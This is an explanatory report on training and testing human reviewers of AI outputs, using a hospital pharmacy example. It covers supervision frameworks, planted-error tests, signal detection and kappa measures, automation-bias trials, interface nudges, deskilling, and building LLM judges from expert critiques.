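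In the pharmacy, a computer could similarly mark a new reviewer wrong for rejecting a summary whose doses were all correct. But if the kidney result was missing, she may have been right to reject the summary until someone found the result. The exercise should account for what she could have known when she decided.

### Supervising trainees who use AI

Hospitals already teach junior doctors through short conversations about their patients. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, describes how supervisors can do this when a junior doctor has used AI. Its strategies are meant to prevent *deskilling* (losing a skill), *never-skilling* (failing to develop it) and *mis-skilling* (AI errors reinforcing bad habits). The review cites a study in which more than a third of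 advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a language model.

Their framework is called DEFT-AI, after its steps: diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and AI recommendation. Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a lecture from a US health system, explains what a supervisor does at each step. With a newcomer who has just approved the pharmacist's summary, the conversation might go like this:

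- **Diagnosis:** The supervisor asks what he thinks about the patient's kidneys, to separate his own reasoning from the tool's output.
- **Evidence:** She asks what supports and what contradicts the kidney figure, and whether he opened the original records.
- **Feedback:** She asks him where his reasoning differed from the tool's output, and which was right. He may realise that he had no view of his own.
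- **Teaching:** She names the skill he needs, which is checking the date of a figure before relying on it.
- **AI recommendation:** She advises him on using the tool safely next time.

A supervisor can do this on a ward round without special software, and can follow up on whatever the trainee says. But she has to choose which cases to discuss, and if she has not noticed the outdated figure herself, she may never start the conversation.

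*From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) proposes using planted errors to teach trainees to review notes that an AI system drafts from a recorded consultation. Trainees would start with one obvious type of error and a reliable record to compare the note with, then move on to subtler errors. Each time, they would estimate how well they had done and compare this with the number of errors they had caught. A trainee who felt thorough but found two errors out of six would learn that they had overestimated their performance, which they would rarely discover on an ordinary shift.

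Some of their exercises go beyond finding wrong facts. A note may contain only correct facts but bury the important one, so trainees would practise reordering it and explain the new order. They would also regularly write notes without AI. Raka and colleagues argue that trainees should learn to write notes before they learn to review them, because writing is how they develop clinical reasoning. In the pharmacy, a newcomer might compile medication lists by hand for some weeks before seeing the tool's summaries.

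These proposals are plausible but untested. Raka and colleagues found no study that had measured whether trainees catch errors in the AI-drafted notes they sign. They call for trials comparing trainees who have had such teaching with trainees who have not.

Shorter courses may still get people to check the riskiest outputs most carefully. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop in which doctors in training use a language model, compare its outputs with their colleagues' and discuss how much checking the clinical risk calls for. Its designers based it on a review of the existing curriculum and discussions with residents and teaching staff. They did not study people who were particularly good at finding errors, so the workshop probably doesn't teach much of that skill.

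### Moral exercises for overseers

A reviewer may also find an error but hesitate to act on it because the ward is busy or a senior doctor wants the summary approved. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (Crafa and Scantamburlo, 2025) describes group exercises designed to develop the judgement and sense of responsibility that oversight needs. The exercises draw partly on early monastic communities, whose members made decisions by reflecting alone and listening carefully to one another.

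Crafa and Scantamburlo ran three pilots between June and December 2024, with a company, a group of AI researchers and a group of students. Participants read about an AI application related to their work. Each listed the application's possible risks and chose one, then listed recommendations and chose one. They sat in a circle and took turns reading their choices aloud without explaining them, while the others took notes as faithfully as they could. Each participant then picked someone else's recommendation that seemed especially relevant and read it aloud.

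The rule against explaining probably stops confident speakers from dominating. In the pharmacy, a junior nurse could point out that rejected summaries leave her without a drug list for the evening round, and the pharmacists would have to write this down before answering. The group might then agree on who prepares a replacement, which would make it easier to reject a bad summary.

A pilot can show whether people will take part in an exercise and what they think of it, but not whether they are better overseers months later. Participants in these exercises also examine an application as a whole and get no practice in checking a particular output. The exercises are best suited to questions that error-detection training doesn't answer, such as how much delay is acceptable to prevent a wrong dose.

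### Combining expert practice with model errors

| Method | Where the lessons come from | What people can learn | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive apprenticeship | An expert at work | How to search, weigh evidence and decide when to stop | Errors that the expert does not notice |
| ShadowBox | Several experts' rankings and reasons | What experts notice, and where they disagree | Open-ended searching, unless the designer adds it |
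| Onboarding | Cases where the AI or people go wrong | When to use the AI's answer and when to ignore it | How to investigate a doubtful answer |
| Training designed with child-protection workers | Workers' needs and habits, and past cases | How a model behaves and how to combine its prediction with one's own judgement | A settled measure of a good decision |
| DEFT-AI | Clinical teaching and the supervisor's own expertise | How to explain and question one's reasoning about a real case | Errors that the supervisor does not notice |
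| Moral exercises | Philosophy and group reflection | How to weigh responsibilities and other people's concerns | Practice in finding errors |

Counting the tool's errors could show that it often drops drugs given by injection, even if no pharmacist has noticed. The count would also show which outputs are nearly always right, so reviewers can focus on the others. But a list of errors does not teach new reviewers how to recognise that a drug is missing or where to look for it, which they can learn from experts.

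An expert can demonstrate how she questions an AI tool's outputs, and much of what she shows will still be useful after the supplier fixes a particular fault. Her knowledge of kidneys, for example, also helps with errors the tool has never made before. But she can pass on cues only for errors she has learned to notice, so newcomers who copy her will also miss what she misses.

A hospital could therefore choose its practice cases from the tool's known errors and have experts work through them for ShadowBox. If the panel catches the missing injections, newcomers can study how the experts noticed them. If the whole panel misses them, the pharmacists and the engineer who installed the tool will need to devise a check, such as comparing each summary with the list of injections the nurses have given.

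## Testing whether trained reviewers catch more errors

Suppose a hospital's new pharmacists reject twice as many AI summaries after training as they did before. They may be catching more errors, or they may only have become nervous and started rejecting good summaries as well. To tell which, the hospital needs to test them on summaries it already knows to be right or wrong.

### What a fair test needs

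A tester can take past summaries that colleagues have checked against the full patient record and plant errors in some of them. She might replace the latest kidney figure with the one from the admission note, or delete a drug. The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones, including those that are hard to spot. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 people with teaching experience reviewed an AI system's scores for teaching videos. The researchers had replaced some of the scores with wrong ones at least two points from the original. A reviewer could catch errors of that size and still miss smaller ones.

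The answer key should also be independent of the AI's output. In the *EduPanel* test, a researcher settled the correct scores after reviewing the experts' ratings, their discussion and the AI's comments. Those comments could have influenced the key, so the researchers also compared results with an average of the ratings the experts gave before seeing any AI scores. In the pharmacy, whoever writes the answer key should work out the right doses from the records without looking at the AI's draft.

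Most of the summaries in the test should be correct, since a newcomer could otherwise get a perfect score by rejecting everything. If five in 100 summaries are wrong on the ward, a realistic test with ten planted errors would need 200 summaries, or five mornings' work. A test with a higher share of errors is shorter, but people may notice how common the errors are and look harder than they normally would. A newcomer who gets an hour for ten summaries may also catch errors that he would miss when checking forty in a morning. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, notes that people rely too much on automation particularly when they are short of time or have a heavy workload.

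The study needs an untrained group because people often do better the second time they take a test, even without training. Reviewers should be assigned to the groups at random, since those who volunteer for a course may be keener than their colleagues. The untrained group should spend the same number of hours on something else, such as a refresher on kidney dosing, and can take the course once the test is over.

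Trained reviewers would recognise the cases they practised on, so the test needs new patients. It should also include errors that the course never mentioned, such as an AI output that misses an allergy a nurse recorded after admission. A reviewer who catches every outdated kidney figure but misses the allergy error has learned a rule about kidneys rather than the habit of asking what else may have changed since the patient arrived.

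The tester should repeat the test some months later with fresh cases, and again when the supplier changes the model. If the trained group no longer catches more errors than the comparison group after the model changes, the course mostly taught the quirks of the old model.

The test also has to separate what reviewers have learned from the help an AI tool gives them while they are being tested. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis with 336 medical trainees, independently varied whether trainees had AI help while learning and whether they had it during the task, which produced four groups. Comparing only trainees who had help at both stages with trainees who had none would not have shown which stage made the difference.

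### Telling skill from suspicion

*Signal detection theory* is a way of measuring how well people distinguish two kinds of thing, such as wrong and correct summaries. A *hit* here means rejecting a wrong summary, and a *false alarm* means rejecting a correct one. The theory combines the two rates into two measures:

**sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)**

**criterion: c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2**

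The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, where 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes about 0.25 and 80% becomes about 0.84. The values are symmetric around 50%, so 20% becomes about −0.84. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the reviewer tells wrong summaries from correct ones, and it is zero if she rejects both equally often. The criterion (c) measures how readily she rejects summaries of either kind. It is positive if she is reluctant to reject and negative if she is quick to reject.

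In this invented example, two courses raise a newcomer's hit rate by the same amount.

| | Before training | After course A | After course B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 1.10 | about 1.10 | about 1.68 |
| Criterion (c) | about 0.29 | about −0.29 | 0 |
| In 100 summaries, five of them wrong | Catches 3, rejects 19 good ones | Catches 4, rejects 38 good ones | Catches 4, rejects 19 good ones |

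Before training, d′ is 0.253 + 0.842, or about 1.10. After course A it is 0.842 + 0.253, also about 1.10. Course A has made the newcomer more suspicious but no better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. A hospital that counted only the errors he caught would rate both courses equally.

Making a reviewer more suspicious can still be worthwhile. After course A, the newcomer catches one more wrong summary in every 100 and rejects 19 more good ones. The ward might accept those extra rejections for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose. But the hospital could probably have got a similar effect without paying for a course, by telling him to reject more summaries.

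The formulas assume that a reviewer's sense of how wrong a summary looks follows two bell curves of equal width, one for correct summaries and one for wrong ones. They also fail when someone catches every error, because z of 100% is infinite, so testers usually lower a perfect score slightly. A reviewer can also be right to reject a summary but for the wrong reason. For example, a newcomer may reject one because he distrusts a harmless skin cream and never notice the kidney dose three lines below. Reviewers should therefore have to mark the line they object to, and the tester should count a hit only if it is the right one.

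Small tests are unreliable whichever measure the tester uses. Each group needs to review roughly 80 planted errors, or ten errors for each of eight pharmacists, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 60% to 80%. The number needed is actually higher, because one person's ten answers tend to resemble each other. Many hospitals do not have 16 new pharmacists for the two groups, so several hospitals would have to run the test together.

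### When there is no answer key

Kawakami and colleagues point out that researchers usually measure appropriate reliance by comparing each decision with one correct label, and that this works only if the label matches both what the AI predicts and what the person is trying to achieve. In social work, criminal justice and healthcare, it often doesn't. A blood test can show whether a dose was right, but staff at a child-abuse hotline rarely get such clear evidence about their decisions. Critical use therefore concerns how people weigh the AI's prediction.

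Kawakami and colleagues ran a randomised online experiment to test whether training changes how novices disagree with an AI in child maltreatment screening. The novices practised AI-assisted decisions at a faster pace than the real job allows, without risk to any family. With practice, their pattern of disagreements with the AI came to resemble that of experienced workers.

The researchers also read the participants' explanations for their decisions and found that they had used the written story of each case, which the model was not given, to learn when to rely on its prediction. This makes the main result more convincing, because novices who had merely become more willing to disagree would not have needed the story.

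Whether the novices had become better at the job depends on how good the experienced workers are. There is some evidence that they are good. When the tool displayed a wrong score, hotline staff in Allegheny County often made the decision that the correct score would have supported. Agreement among experts can also be informative, although experts who agree can all be wrong in the same way. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) uses the consistency of experts' decisions to improve algorithms, and applies the idea to child maltreatment calls.

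Studies that use cases with known answers show how far experts can be trusted as a model for others. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

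| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A newcomer who learned to respond like the very experienced radiologists would resist far more of the AI's wrong suggestions but would still give the wrong rating in more than half of those cases. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that radiology residents with more training were much less prone to automation bias, with an odds ratio of 0.09. That study had only about 20 residents, who judged written cases without seeing images.

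Experts can also err by rejecting correct AI output. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how experienced tutors and people who had never tutored used AI in teaching decisions. The novices followed the AI more often. They were misled more when it was wrong, but they were right more often overall because the AI was usually right. Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, reports that people tend to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. If so, training those novices to treat AI output as the tutors did could have lowered their overall accuracy.

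Resembling experts is therefore a reasonable first sign of success, but a tester should look for others. Grimon and Mills used children's later hospital visits to judge decisions at a Colorado hotline, in a study that took more than a year and involved thousands of children. A faster and smaller test is to give reviewers pairs of cases that differ in one fact. For example, the risk score in both cases might be high mainly because of the father's record, but he lives with the child in the first and is in prison in the second. The score should count for less in the second case, and a tester can tell this without knowing the right decision in either. A reviewer who treats the two cases alike is not practising critical use, however closely her overall pattern matches the experts'.

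Online exercises also don't reproduce a frightened caller or a supervisor who wants an answer. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that even the best randomised trials in social policy may not reflect how people behave in the field. Novices who disagreed with the AI during the experiment in the way experts do might defer to it more at the end of a long shift.

### Courses built on cognitive task analysis

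Most of the evidence on whether experts' knowledge improves training comes from other kinds of work. Tofel-Grehl and Feldon's meta-analysis averaged the results of studies from various fields that compared training based on cognitive task analysis with training whose content came from other sources.

The average effect was large, with a Hedges's g of 0.871. Hedges's g is the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations, with a small correction for group size. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.871 means the average person in the task-analysis group did better than about 81% of the comparison group.

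Both groups had some training, so the meta-analysis estimates the value of better training content. The pharmacy equivalent would be comparing a course that teaches the potassium cue with one that tells people to "verify dose". The result suggests that long interviews with the pharmacist would be worth the effort.

However, the effect varied substantially with the method of task analysis and the setting, and Tofel-Grehl and Feldon had relatively few studies. A hospital could not expect the average effect of 0.871 from its own course. Trials of ShadowBox and of lateral reading lessons also suggest that people can learn experts' habits, but they did not use outputs from the AI systems that reviewers now check. A higher score on a general test may also reflect both more skill and more suspicion, and false alarms matter a great deal when most outputs are correct.

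### Physicians with AI training

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial that exposed AI-trained physicians to planted errors, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 participants worked in Pakistan and had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically.

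Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians got the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other physicians then scored the answers without knowing who had received the errors.

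| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages probably understate how much the wrong advice lowered scores in the cases where it was given. If they cover all six cases, and both groups did equally well on the three where both had sound advice, the whole 14-point difference came from the other three, where the physicians with bad advice would have scored about 28 points lower. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

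The trial is good evidence that 20 hours of general training does not make physicians safe from a model's errors. Every participant had taken the training, so we can't tell whether it helped, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether the physicians given three bad recommendations would have done better with no recommendations.

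A related trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, tested whether access to a language model improves diagnosis. Its 60 participants had all received AI training too, so it provides little evidence about what the training added. To measure that, researchers would have to give the course to some physicians but not others, then show both groups the same mixture of good and bad recommendations.

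The content of the course may matter as much as its length. Practice on planted errors might work better than lectures, but the evidence is thin. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) reports a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture and then did an exercise with an AI chatbot, and it notes that few studies have evaluated automation bias at this stage of training. A useful trial would compare three groups: one that takes a general course, one that spends the same number of hours practicing on planted errors, and one that does neither.

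### Changing the screen instead

A hospital could also change how the tool presents its output instead of training its reviewers. *Show me the evidence* (2026) sorts remedies for over-reliance by whether they encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves or help them judge how reliable the AI is.

*Cognitive forcing* is a way of making people consider the evidence. Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI-assisted decisions in 2021. One version withholds the AI's answer until the person has committed to their own. In the pharmacy, the pharmacist could see the drug and the latest laboratory results on screen and enter a dose before seeing the one in the summary. She would then catch the outdated kidney figure without remembering to look for it.

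This works less well for a drug that the tool has left out, since the screen only prompts for doses of drugs on the list. It also takes time: with twenty drugs in each of forty summaries, the pharmacist would have to enter 800 doses in a morning. The hospital might require doses only for dangerous drugs that the kidneys clear.

The COPD experiment suggested that committing to an answer first can also make people stubborn. It keeps the AI from influencing their first judgement, but they still have to learn what to do when the AI disagrees with them.

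Later designs try to help with this by putting the two answers side by side. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) describes a practice tool for students that draws on Buçinca and colleagues' work. After the AI suggested a different way to phrase a remark, students compared the suggestion with their own words and reflected on the difference. They engaged with these reflections nine times as much as with reflections on a whole session, and tended to combine the two versions instead of copying the AI's. In an earlier pilot, some students had at first treated the AI's feedback as authoritative. These results are encouraging for learning, but they don't show that anyone caught more errors, because a student can thoughtfully combine her own good answer with a bad suggestion.

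Other designs show people how far to trust each answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians received six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model than in the team's earlier trial. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a percentage and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The percentage was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

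The physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). The interval is wide, so the true benefit could be very small or quite large. Still, this is the clearest evidence so far that changing the screen can help people who have already had AI training.

It is less clear what the physicians were doing differently. A red light shows a physician which recommendation to doubt, and the hospital pharmacist finds that part of the job hardest to explain. The physician still has to work out what is wrong, but he may never learn to notice a suspicious answer without the light. The ratings also depend on how reliable the models are. If the three models use the same admission note, they might all rate the outdated kidney figure as correct, and the pharmacist would see a green light. She might then check that line less carefully than she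 would without a light.

A well-designed screen helps every reviewer from the first day, including those who are tired or missed the course. Training can help with faults the designer never thought of, and reviewers keep it when the hospital buys a different tool. A hospital considering both could test whether the course still adds anything once the screen is in place by dividing its reviewers into four groups, which would get the course, the new screen, both or neither. Neither trial by Qazi and colleagues can show this, because every physician in them had been through AI training.

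### How long the skill lasts

Reviewers may do well just after a course but forget most of it within months. The ShadowBox trials tested trainees on the day of the training, so they did not measure how much trainees remembered later. AI review may be a hard skill to keep, because a reviewer who rarely sees an outdated kidney figure gets little practice at spotting one. To refresh and measure the skill, the hospital could plant an error in the queue every few weeks, as long as someone removes it before the summary reaches the ward.

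Using AI may also weaken the skills people need to check it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel in which AI tools can point out growths that may become cancer. A 2025 study looked at how well endoscopists, the doctors who do these examinations, found growths without AI after they had become used to it. Medical Economics reports that researchers have already documented a loss of proficiency among endoscopists.

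A study like this can show that doctors do worse without the tool than they did before it arrived. This matters to patients whatever the reason, since tools break down and not every clinic has one. But comparing two periods isn't enough to show that the tool caused the decline. The patients may have been different, or the doctors may have had more examinations each day. If doctors can choose when to switch the AI on, they may also leave it off for particular kinds of patient.

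Even if the tool was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may be so used to the tool pointing out growths that they look less carefully when it is off. A doctor with this habit could probably recover quickly with a reminder, whereas one who can no longer recognise a flat growth would need retraining. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking doctors to examine recorded videos without AI, after warning them that some contain growths. If the doctors find as many growths as they used to, the problem is attention rather than skill.

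Researchers could also randomly assign some doctors to work without AI for some months, then test all the doctors without it. In the pharmacy, some newcomers might compile medication lists by hand one day a week while others always start from the AI's draft. If both groups can still compile a correct list without AI after a year, the hospital has less reason to worry about deskilling.

A study would still need to test reviewers on the AI's summaries, because finding a growth without help is a different task from judging whether an AI has marked one correctly. A pharmacist could become slower at writing lists and better at spotting the tool's mistakes. But the two skills overlap. The hospital pharmacist caught the outdated figure because she knew what failing kidneys do to potassium. Someone who no longer thinks about kidneys when the tool supplies the dose would have no reason to question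 that figure.

Working with AI can sometimes teach people skills they keep when the tool is gone. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They trained on 100 images with the correct answers as feedback, practised with predictions from an AI system that was 94% accurate, and then judged new images without feedback or AI. During practice, some saw the AI's original probabilities, which were often too cautious, while others saw corrected probabilities or only a verdict of cancer or no cancer. The badly calibrated AI improved people's own calibration, meaning that their stated probabilities came closer to how often they were right. This suggests that the version of a tool with the most accurate probabilities doesn't always teach people the most. The test followed the practice, so it doesn't show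 what happens after months of daily use.

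## Using expert critiques to build automated reviewers

Even a well-taught pharmacist can check only a limited number of summaries in a morning. A hospital could also give an expert's written judgements to a language model and have it check every summary. An *automated reviewer* is a language model instructed or trained to criticise or score an AI system's outputs. Researchers often call it an "LLM (large language model) judge".

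### From critiques to verdicts

Hamel Husain, who has helped over 30 companies set up ways of evaluating their AI products, calls his version of the procedure *critique shadowing*. He describes it in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide on his website hamel.dev:

1. The company picks one expert, or at most two, whose judgement matters most for the product.
2. Developers collect varied outputs, using real requests or requests that a language model has made up.
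3. The expert passes or fails each output and writes down why. Husain starts with about 30 outputs and continues until he sees no new kinds of failure.
4. The developers fix any obvious faults in the product.
5. They put guidelines and some of the expert's critiques into a language model's instructions, and tell the model to write a critique before it gives a verdict.
6. They compare the model's verdicts with the expert's, examine the disagreements, revise the instructions and try again.

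Husain prefers pass or fail to a five-point scale because people rarely know what separates a 3 from a 4. The critique records the finer distinctions, and he wants it to be detailed enough for a new employee to understand. "Wrong dose" would be too short. For the summary with the outdated kidney figure, the pharmacist might write:

> This is a fail. The full dose is right for the kidney figure in the summary, but that figure comes from the admission note. A blood test from two days later shows much worse kidney function. The new potassium treatment was a sign that the figure might be old. Other lines in the summary may be out of date too.

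The model also needs the blood test. Husain lists missing context among the common mistakes in such instructions. If the model receives only the summary and the admission note, it will find that they match and miss the error, however good the critiques are.

Husain used the method at Honeycomb, a software company whose tool turns plain-English requests into database queries. In one critique, the company's expert, Phillip Carter, failed a query for the "slowest trace" because it would show the longest duration over time without identifying the trace. After three rounds of revision, the model agreed with Carter more than 90% of the time. Carter also realised from reading the model's critiques that he had judged some unusual cases inconsistently, so an expert's criteria can change during this process, as in any grading.

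The 90% comes from one expert and one product, and each revision of the instructions responded to earlier disagreements. A fair final test needs outputs that played no part in writing the instructions. This is hard when the expert has graded very few outputs, but *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) shows one way to do it. The researchers gave a model a legal expert's assessments of four documents as examples and had it judge a fifth, then repeated this with a different document left out each time.

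### Examples, instructions or training data

The simplest way to use an expert's work is to show the model a few graded examples. Of the 49 studies covered in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 12 did this, using one to twelve examples.

An expert may have left hundreds of critiques on drafts over the years, and a model can try to turn them into general instructions. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read experts' comments on particular passages and write a rubric that would explain them. A model then used the rubric to predict the comments on other passages. When a prediction differed from the real comment, the system recorded which criteria had led to the prediction, and a model added, split, narrowed or removed criteria. In one task involving research proposals, ten rounds of this process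 expanded the rubric from five criteria to nine.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, made the predictions and scored them from 0 to 10 for how well they matched the real comments. Across nine tasks, the average score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 with the revised one. Most of the gain came from seven tasks in which a model had written the comments from an existing rubric, so there was a rubric to rediscover. Real experts may not follow anything as tidy as a rubric, and on the two tasks with comments from people, the scores rose only from 3.00 to 3.42 and from 7.98 to 8.71.

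Yoshida and colleagues also told the model which passage to comment on. In the pharmacy, this would mean pointing to the kidney line and asking what is wrong with it, even though finding that line is the part of the job that takes the most skill.

Developers can also train a model on critiques, but experts have written far fewer critiques than scores. For *MuseCritic* (2026), a system that judges songs, researchers had experts' scores but hardly any written reasons, so they used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write reasons that fit the scores and checked them by hand. These reasons may be sensible, but they may not be the experts' own. If a hospital kept only the pharmacist's rejections, a model could invent a plausible reason for each and never mention potassium. *EnGRICH* (2026) instead uses critiques written by people to improve a model that compares answers. It splits each model-written critique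 into separate claims before matching them to the human critiques, so one correct point can't hide several unsupported ones.

Some critics learn without expert critiques. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) trained a small model to give advice by rewarding it when the model it advised completed its task. The advice raised a small model's success rate on the MuSiQue question set by 25 percentage points, and it also helped models not used in the training. But on tasks that a model can solve in one go, the critic can learn to write the whole answer for the other model to copy. The method also needs a quick and clear measure of success, which pharmacies rarely have.

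### How HealthBench applies physicians' criteria

*HealthBench*, which OpenAI published in 2025, uses physicians' criteria to score replies in health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. The physicians wrote criteria for what a reply to each conversation should contain or avoid, and gave each criterion a weight from −10 to +10 points. A language model judges separately whether the reply meets each criterion, and the weights of the criteria it meets determine the reply's score.

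A pharmacy version might give 10 points if every dose fits the latest kidney result and 8 if the summary lists every current drug. It might subtract 4 for a kidney figure without a date. The pharmacist's summary would earn the 8 points but lose 4, for a score of 4 out of a possible 18. If the tool had also left out an allergy, the score would still be 4, because no criterion covers allergies.

To check the grading model, GPT-4.1, OpenAI compared its verdicts with physicians' on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the physicians' 60,896 judgements. Usually two physicians had judged whether a reply met a criterion, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other (55% to 75% for both). Its macro F1 score was 0.709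 out of 1. This measure gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria, so a model can't score well by always choosing the more common verdict.

Agreeing with physicians as often as they agree with each other is a low standard for an automated reviewer if physicians often disagree for avoidable reasons. Borgohain and Mariathas found disagreement in 28% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, but in only about 13% where the medical question was uncertain, which was no more than in cases without any uncertainty. Missing information explained only about 3% of the overall variation, so supplying it would not end most disagreements. Still, when a hospital's model and pharmacist disagree, the hospital should first check that both had the same blood test results.

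Agreement on the criteria also doesn't show whether they cover the errors that matter. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a model insert one error into each of a set of AI replies to medical questions. Clinicians reviewed a sample, and in about 80% of their reviews they judged that the error could change a diagnosis or treatment. The researchers then scored the original and altered replies with the criteria from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks. On all three, the most common result was a tie. Counting a tie as half a win, the original beat the altered reply 59.9% of the time on HealthBench, compared with 50% expected by chance.

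The clinicians agreed that wrong doses mattered, but these were among the errors that changed the scores least. A physician who writes criteria in advance can't anticipate every number a model might get wrong. Training a model on such scores also wouldn't teach it to avoid these errors.

Farrow and colleagues then had a system split replies into claims and search for evidence on each. It flagged the planted error in about 78% of 380 pairs that the criteria had left tied. But it also flagged something in 55% of the original replies, and nobody had established how many of those flags were correct. A search like this probably wouldn't catch the pharmacist's error either, because medical references would confirm that a full dose suits someone with healthy kidneys, and only the patient's records show that hers are failing.

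### Cohen's kappa

Two reviewers will agree most of the time if nearly every output is good and both approve nearly everything. *Cohen's kappa*, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each rejected their usual share of outputs at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. In this invented example, an expert and a model review the same 100 outputs:

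| | Model rejects | Model approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert rejects** | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| **Expert approves** | 2 | 88 | 90 |
| **Total** | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The expert and the model both reject 3 outputs and both approve 88, so they agree on 91%. By chance, both would reject 10% × 5% = 0.5% of outputs and both would approve 90% × 95% = 85.5%, for a total of 86%. Kappa is therefore (0.91 − 0.86) ÷ (1 − 0.86), or about 0.36. If the expert is right, the model misses seven of the ten bad outputs. A model that approved everything would still agree with the expert 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

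Kappa does not distinguish missed errors from false alarms. Suppose a second model rejects 25 outputs, including eight of the ten bad ones. It agrees with the expert on only 81% of outputs, and its kappa is about 0.37, close to the first model's. But it misses two bad outputs instead of seven, and rejects 17 good ones instead of two. A hospital worried about dangerous doses would probably prefer the second model, but would choose the first if it compared only raw agreement.

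Husain used raw agreement at Honeycomb because about half the queries there were bad. For less balanced sets, he recommends reporting *recall*, the share of bad outputs that the model rejects, and *precision*, the share of its rejections that are right. The first model has a recall of 30% and a precision of 60%, and the second has 80% and 32%.

Researchers also describe similar kappas in different words. *AppellateGen* (2026), which compared a model with four legal experts on 50 cases, calls a kappa of 0.452 "substantial". Borgohain and Mariathas follow a widely used scale and call 0.43 "moderate". Their kappa came from three models that sorted criteria into types and agreed 80% of the time, when 65% was expected by chance.

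### Agreement with specialists

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of AI answers to 25 questions in their own field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to act as a specialist. Ten lay people for each field later did the same task.

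| Agreement on which answer was better | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists and GPT-4 | 64% | 60% |
| Specialists and GPT-4 acting as a specialist | 68% | 64% |
| Specialists with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Lay people and GPT-4 | 80% | 80% |

Tossing a coin would produce 50% agreement. If people chose each answer about equally often, 64% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only 0.28, and the dietitians' 75% agreement with each other corresponds to a kappa of 0.50.

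The written reasons help explain the gap. GPT-4 tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the specialists wanted short answers that a client could follow. GPT-4 also often overlooked harmful advice. One psychologist objected strongly to an answer that told someone what condition they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 agreed more with lay people because developers train such models mostly on lay people's preferences.

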